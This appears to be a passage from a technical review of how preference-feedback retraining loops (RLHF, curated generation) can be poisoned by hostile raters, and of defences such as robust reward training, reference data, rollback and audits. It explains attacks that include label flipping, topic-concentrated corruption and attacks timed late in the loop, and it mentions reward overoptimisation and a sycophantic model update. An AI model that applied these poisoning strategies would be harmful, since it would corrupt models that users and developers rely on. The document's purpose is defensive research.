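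The labels in this experiment were honest, and the correction depends on that. If hostile raters have just pushed up B's reward with false labels, the estimated correction treats the increase as evidence that the reward model had underrated B, and gives B a further bonus. The correction is meant to remedy honest errors that reinforce themselves, but it could therefore speed up a deliberate attack. This follows from the formula, though nobody appears to have tested it in a retraining loop under attack.

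Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) report a more encouraging result about repeated rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Overoptimisation occurs when a model's score under the reward model keeps rising while its genuine reward stagnates or falls. They ran four rounds with a small language model and used a much larger reward model as a stand-in for people. In each round, the larger model labelled the current language model's answers to 1,000 prompts.

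The gap between the learned and genuine rewards shrank over the rounds, but little after the third. Training each reward model on the pooled labels from all rounds worked best, especially when each round also restarted from the original language model. When each round instead continued from the previous round's language model, the model did not recover from early overoptimisation, and its average genuine reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

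The two studies are compatible. In additional experiments, Gauthier and colleagues found collapse most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the genuine reward, and their main toy experiment kept only the latest 50 examples. Wolf and colleagues kept every label and saw the best results. But neither study included an attacker, and when feedback is corrupted, keeping every label also keeps the false ones.

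Their most useful finding for an audit is that the mean rewards from the learned and the genuine reward model came close together, but the full distributions diverged again as the language model moved further from its starting point. A loop that trains on the best-scoring outputs depends mostly on the top of the reward distribution. Trusted people should therefore judge a sample of the outputs that the reward model would select, as well as a random sample.

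Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from all rounds. With small reward models, averaging their scores was no better than using the latest one. With larger ones, both averaging and taking the lowest score for each output did nearly as well as pooling the data. Taking the lowest score is attractive as a defence because one corrupted reward model can't raise the combined score of an output that the others score low, though it can still lower the score of any output users like.

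### How accurate the reward model has to be

Some errors are tolerable, and Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculate how many in a simplified case. A model generates answers to yes-or-no questions, and a fraction p of them are wrong. A verifier, which plays the part of the reward model, keeps each correct answer with probability c and each wrong one with probability w. A new model then trains on what remains. With unlimited data, it becomes perfectly accurate if

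$$p < \frac{1}{1 + w/c}$$

and perfectly inaccurate if p is above this threshold. The condition is the same as $(1-p)\,c > p\,w$, so all that matters is whether most of the kept answers are correct.

A mediocre verifier can be enough. If it keeps 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, the generator can be wrong up to about 67% of the time and still produce a perfect successor. Without selection, the limit is 50%. This sharp cutoff depends on unlimited data and on a simple classifier that learns the majority answer.

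A generative model in the curated loop reproduces the mixture it trains on, so each round multiplies the ratio of wrong to correct answers by w/c, where w and c are the rates at which the verifier keeps wrong and correct answers. With the same verifier, the share of wrong answers goes from 60% to 43%, then 27%, and it keeps falling as long as the verifier keeps correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. If the verifier keeps wrong answers at a higher rate, even a generator that starts out nearly perfect eventually fails.

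Feng and colleagues assume that the verifier treats every answer independently and with the same error rates. An attacker who concentrates on one topic breaks this assumption. Suppose 30% of the generated answers are wrong, and the verifier normally keeps 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the attack swaps these rates on one topic, 63% of the kept answers there are wrong, and a model that learns the topic separately gets it wrong. The threshold therefore has to hold on every topic that matters, which an average over all topics can't show.

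Their experiments, which also covered a single round, suggest that general ability is a poor basis for choosing a verifier. When the language model Llama-2 wrote summaries of news articles, selection by Llama-2 itself gave better results than selection by the newer Llama-3. A developer who replaces suspect raters with a stronger AI judge should test that judge on the actual selection task.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) extends the question to repeated retraining, using linear regression as a simple case. Whether verified synthetic data improves the model in the short term depends on the amount of data, the verifier's bias, and how strictly the verifier selects. An early improvement is therefore weak evidence that the verifier is sound, as the earlier example with outputs A, B and C showed.

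## How the defences hold up over many rounds

Most of the evidence for these defences concerns a single round. A typical guarantee limits the error in the learned reward after one batch of corrupted feedback. When retraining is repeated, how useful that guarantee is depends on how much a small remaining error grows over later rounds.

### How a leftover error builds up

For very large K and no reference data, each round multiplies the odds between two outputs by e to the power of their difference in reward. Suppose a defence leaves an error of δ in that difference, always in the same direction. After T rounds, the odds are off by a factor of

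$$e^{T\delta}$$

An error of 0.05 shifts the odds by about 5% in one round, which few checks would detect. Over 40 rounds, the shift compounds to a factor of 7.4.

Genuine preferences compound in the same way. If honest users give A a reward that is g higher than B's and the error favours B, the odds of A grow by a factor of $e^{T(g-\delta)}$. A constant error smaller than g therefore slows A's growth but can't change the eventual winner. The table shows A's share after 40 rounds for a model that starts with equal shares.

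| Genuine lead of A | No error | Error of 0.05 favouring B | Eventual winner with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% | B |
| 0.04 | 83% | 40% | B |
| 0.06 | 92% | 60% | A |
| 0.10 | 98% | 88% | A |

Corrupted feedback hardly affects strong preferences, but it does affect near-ties, as Zhao and colleagues' instability theorem would suggest, and the damage to them is already large after 40 rounds. Showing fewer candidates slows the accumulation of this damage. When rewards are nearly equal, the exponent is multiplied by (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of candidates shown, so the same error shifts the odds by a factor of 4.5 for K = 4 and 2.7 for K = 2. Showing fewer candidates also slows the effect of honest preferences between such outputs by the same amount.

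The calculation assumes that the errors are all in the same direction. If the developer collects fresh votes every round and the errors are random, they partly cancel, and their total grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. Random errors of about 0.05 then typically shift the odds by a factor of 1.4 over 40 rounds. But if the developer trains a reward model once and reuses it for all 40 rounds, the same random error repeats every round and doesn't cancel.

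To keep the odds within a factor of 1.5 of the honest result, the constant error can be at most 0.08 over five rounds and 0.01 over forty. Measuring a near-tie that precisely (to within one standard error) takes about 600 comparisons per round in the first case and 39,000 in the second. Eight times as many rounds require 64 times as many comparisons in each round.

More data doesn't remove the error if the attacker corrupts a fixed fraction of it. Suppose users like A and B equally and an attacker flips 1% of the labels on that comparison. The reward model then learns a 51-to-49 preference, an error of 0.04, which compounds to a factor of 5 over 40 rounds.

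*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong et al., 2024) proves that its method's reward estimate can converge to the true reward as the dataset grows. The method allows a separate correction for each label but penalises corrections, so most stay at zero. The proof requires the number of false labels to grow more slowly than the dataset, as it would if there were 100 false labels in 10,000 and 1,000 in a million. If a tenth of users were hostile, they would supply 1,000 false labels in the first case and 100,000 in the second. The guarantee would not apply because the number of false labels would grow as fast as the dataset.

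### Attackers who adapt or wait

Wei and Zhang's attacker chose new flips every round, and an attacker can also choose which rounds to attack. If corrupted feedback only adds an error to the reward, the timing makes no difference for very large K, because the loop multiplies the same factors in a different order. Timing can matter when malicious raters pick outputs directly, because their effect depends on what the model currently produces.

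Suppose the two-output model runs for ten rounds, and attackers cast 80% of the votes in five of them. If they attack in the first five rounds, the honest rounds that follow bring A back to 96%. If they attack in the last five, A ends at 75%, because no honest rounds follow and because B is rare by then, which makes each vote for it more effective. A check just before release is therefore more useful than one at the start.

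Research on online learning, where feedback arrives while the system is still learning, deals with such attackers more directly. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, tested a defence in a simulated 11 × 11 grid. The learner chooses moves, and raters compare each move with a fixed reference move m times. An attacker can change at most c of those answers, and the learner knows c. If raters prefer the move in a fraction v of the answers, the defence replaces v with

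$$v + \frac{c}{c+m}\,(1-v)$$

This raises every score, the low ones most, without changing their order. A move that attackers have marked down then looks good enough to try again. Yang, Lyu and colleagues prove that the learner finds a nearly optimal strategy if m is large enough. Once c is large, m must grow in proportion to c.

In the simulation, the defended learner chose the best move 97.72% of the time over 25 million trials, the same percentage as the standard method achieved without an attack. But the test was extremely mild. The paper's formulas and settings imply about 8 trillion answers per move, of which the attacker could change about 5 million, fewer than one in a million. The paper gives no result for the standard method under this capped attack, so the experiment doesn't show that the defence made a difference.

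Without a cap, the attack made the standard learner adopt the attacker's preferred move across the grid. The attack also took less effort as it succeeded, because the learner made fewer of the moves that the attacker had to discredit. Attacking a curated loop would get easier in the same way, since attackers don't need to vote against outputs that the model no longer produces.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) limits the total number of flips instead. The learner collects T comparisons, one at a time. The attacker sees each true answer before deciding whether to flip it, and can flip up to B answers in total, at any time. The learner tries to maximise the average over the worst fraction s of outcomes, so s = 1 gives the ordinary average.

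The defence gives a comparison less weight when earlier data say little about the features it involves, because a false answer would do the most damage there. It sets the weight before the answer arrives. Like Trim's impact score, the weight therefore doesn't depend on the label, but it changes as data accumulate. Leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller terms, the total shortfall over all T comparisons is at most

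$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{T}{s}} + \frac{dB}{\kappa s}$$

where d is the number of features and κ measures how clearly answers reflect differences in reward. The second term is the cost of the attack. It is the same whether the attacker spends the flips at once or saves them, so waiting can't raise the limit. If B stays fixed, the average loss per comparison tends to zero. If the attacker flips a fixed fraction of all answers, it doesn't. The learner must also know an upper limit on B.

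In a small simulated task with nine strategies, 6,000 comparisons and 20 flips, this weighting kept the total shortfall between 2,603 and 2,700 under four attacks. A robust version that weighted all comparisons equally had a shortfall of between 5,367 and 5,505. A method with no protection could do better than both because it explored less cautiously, but its stated margins of error became unreliable, and with 80 flips they failed to contain the true reward in every trial. The experiment supports the weighting, but it doesn't show that protection reduces the shortfall at such low levels of corruption.

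Other online methods change the raters' weights as they learn. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) shows that weighting all raters equally can leave an average loss that never disappears when raters misreport strategically. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, adjust each worker's weight by the accuracy of past feedback. They prove that workers then do best by reporting truthfully and that the total loss grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. Their example is traffic prediction, where later events can show who was right, a check that isn't available for preferences between pictures.

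If the reward error in a curated loop shrank at that rate, any genuine preference would eventually outweigh the error, because the preference's effect grows in proportion to T. An exact tie would still drift without limit, but more slowly.

The online guarantees also rely on the learner being able to retry any option, whatever the attacker did earlier. This holds for the moves in the grid and the nine strategies, but not in a curated loop, where earlier picks determine which outputs raters see.

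### What honest feedback can restore

When an attack ends, honest raters push the model back, but they can only pick outputs that it still produces. In the two-output model with very large K, ten rounds with only hostile raters reduce A from half of the output to about one in 59,000. In theory, ten rounds with only honest raters would restore it completely. But a training set of 25,000 picks would contain 0.4 copies of A on average, and more likely than not it would contain none. A model that exactly reproduced a set without A would never produce A again.

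Real generators generalise, so they might still produce an occasional A, but the raters would rarely see one. With four candidates for each of 25,000 picks, a round has 100,000 candidates, so an output with a probability of one in a million appears about once in ten rounds.

Outputs can also disappear without an attack. Falahati and colleagues study a loop with two groups of raters and very large K. They show that if each round cuts the probability of every output outside both groups' near-best choices by at least a certain factor, the combined share of these outputs shrinks towards zero at that rate. If the share halves every round, outputs that made up 10% of what the model produces fall below one in 25,000 after 12 rounds. If users later came to want these outputs, honest voting would be too late to bring them back.

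A small amount of reference data is enough to prevent this. Suppose it makes up 1% of each training set and half of it is A. Even if all raters are hostile for a long time, A stays at about 0.75% of the output, or nearly 190 images in 25,000. If honest raters then take over, A reaches 71% after five rounds. With honest raters throughout, the same reference data would lower A's share by less than one percentage point. A 1% share of reference data is far below what Zhao and colleagues' stability theorem requires, and it hardly weakens an attack while the attack lasts, but it keeps the damage reversible.

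The other remedy is to restore a saved model, as OpenAI did after the sycophantic GPT-4o update. But a developer with a retraining loop also has to decide what to do with the feedback collected since that model was saved.

To recover from an attack, the developer needs a versioned record of every round, including the model, the reward model, the reference data, the candidates shown, the votes and the accounts that cast them. The developer can't exactly repeat the later rounds without the attackers' votes, because the model would have produced different candidates, and nobody has voted on those. The honest votes are still useful if the record includes the rejected candidates, because each pick then yields preference pairs for training a clean reward model. That reward model can judge the restored model's outputs.

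The longer a developer takes to notice a problem, the further back the saved versions must go. A steady attack that lowers a reward model's accuracy from 75% to 70% takes about 480 trusted comparisons to detect, as calculated earlier. At 100 comparisons per round, detection takes five rounds.

Delaying the use of new feedback reduces the need for rollback. If the developer holds votes back for five rounds, the same test can finish before those votes affect the model, and discarding them requires no retraining. The delay helps only if trusted raters or an investigation of the accounts provides evidence in the meantime. It also makes the model slower to follow real changes in taste. In a loop that trains directly on picks, held-back picks reflect the style of an older model generation, whereas a reward model can use old comparisons more easily.

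A rollback doesn't recall pictures that the corrupted model has already published. Other developers may have trained on them by then.

### When models train on each other's outputs

Zhang and colleagues found that when models learn from each other, curation can make a model less aligned with its own users, even if the raters are honest.

A simplified version of their main example has a text model and an image model. Curation adds 1 to the only feature of the text that users value and subtracts 1 from a second feature, which is an improvement on its own. The image model then learns from the text and turns each unit of the second feature into 1.5 units of the first. When the text model learns from the images, the drop of 1 in the second feature comes back as a drop of 1.5 in the first, for a net loss of 0.5.

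The published example has a more complicated exchange between the models and also gives −0.5. But with its numbers, repeated retraining would move away from the balance point where this loss occurs, because one combination of features grows about 1.6-fold on each pass through both models. The simplified version does settle, so the reversal doesn't depend on this instability.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two image generators on CIFAR-10, one whose users preferred warm colours and one whose users preferred cool ones. Each training set had 8,000 images, half real and half curated. The researchers then added 2,000 curated images to the warm model's set, which raised its curated share to 60%. The added images usually brought the warm model closer to its users' tastes when at most 30% of the generated images in its training set came from the cool model. In one setting where that share was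 larger, they moved the warm model further away. When both models depended heavily on each other, neither satisfied its users and extra curation changed little.

A developer may not notice such an influence. In another experiment, two small language models each trained only on data from the other. One summarised long articles and the other paraphrased short texts. Each model's scores on its own task hardly changed, but it behaved differently on the kind of text the other model handled.

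The users in these experiments had conflicting tastes, and nobody was attacking. But the update rule works the same way in both cases, so a platform with entirely honest raters could import another platform's corruption. The two-output model gives an idea of the scale. Suppose attackers have made another platform produce only B, and the honest platform gets a share of its training data from there. The table shows A's long-run share of the honest platform's output, which would otherwise be 100%.

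| Imported share of training data | K = 2 | Very large K | Very large K, own raters also judge the imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 85% | 94% |
| 20% | 50% | 70% | 88% |

In the last column, the developer puts imported images among the candidates instead of adding them directly to the training set. This removes more than half the damage. Checking the platform's own accounts would not help, since its raters are all honest.

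Zhang and colleagues suggest using more real data, importing less of other models' curated data, or cutting some connections between models. Their convergence result requires both models to train on enough real data, but a developer controls only one of them. They also propose making small trial changes to estimate whether more curation would help, but concede that the quantities needed for this are hard to estimate for large models.

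### Putting the defences together

A developer who wanted to use all of these defences could apply them in this order:

1. Limit accounts and votes per account, and store every vote with the candidates the rater saw.
2. Hold new votes back while checks run.
3. Remove or down-weight unreliable raters, and combine votes where several people judged the same outputs.
4. Train the reward model with a method that tolerates some false labels.
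5. Compare the reward model with trusted judgements before it selects anything.
6. Select from the model's own outputs and any imported ones.
7. Add the reference data and train the next generation.
8. Test the new model, save it with its data, and release it.

Account limits come first because reputation scores offer little protection if attackers can open new accounts freely. The reference data is added after selection, so votes cannot remove it.

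The defences can also interfere with each other. For example, filters remove the disagreement that an audit relies on. When 30% of raters favour B, the earlier filter, which removes accounts that cast six or more of their ten votes for B, raises A's win rate in mixed pairs from 60% to 75% for K = 2. The filtered votes alone don't show whether the filter removed saboteurs or ordinary users, so an audit has to use the stored original votes.

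Combining votes can make a later correction for noise inaccurate. Suppose every rater prefers A, but 30% of the votes are randomly flipped. A majority of five votes is right 83.7% of the time. If the developer then applies Chowdhury and colleagues' correction with the original flip rate, the estimated preference for A is an impossible (83.7% − 30%)/(1 − 2 × 30%) = 134%. Filtering causes a related problem because the false labels that remain are the ones that resemble normal labels. These are less likely to be random, and the correction works badly against flips that an attacker has chosen.

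Reference data makes an attack harder to see in the finished model. In the earlier two-output comparison, when 30% of raters were malicious, A lost four percentage points with 80% reference data and ten with none. A developer who relies on a large share of reference data should look for attacks in the votes and the reward model, where the signal is stronger.

Calculations like these can reveal conflicts between defences, but they can't show how a whole pipeline would perform. Ju and colleagues combined two filters, and Yang, Xu and Lai combined trimming with a penalty, each for a single round. Wei and Zhang tested a defence inside an attacked loop, but their only defence was adding real data. None of these experiments ran several kinds of defence together over many rounds. A convincing test would let the attacker respond to the full pipeline in every round, then continue with honest raters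 to see how much the model recovers. It would also need a clean run with the same reference data, to separate performance lost to the defences from damage done by the attack.
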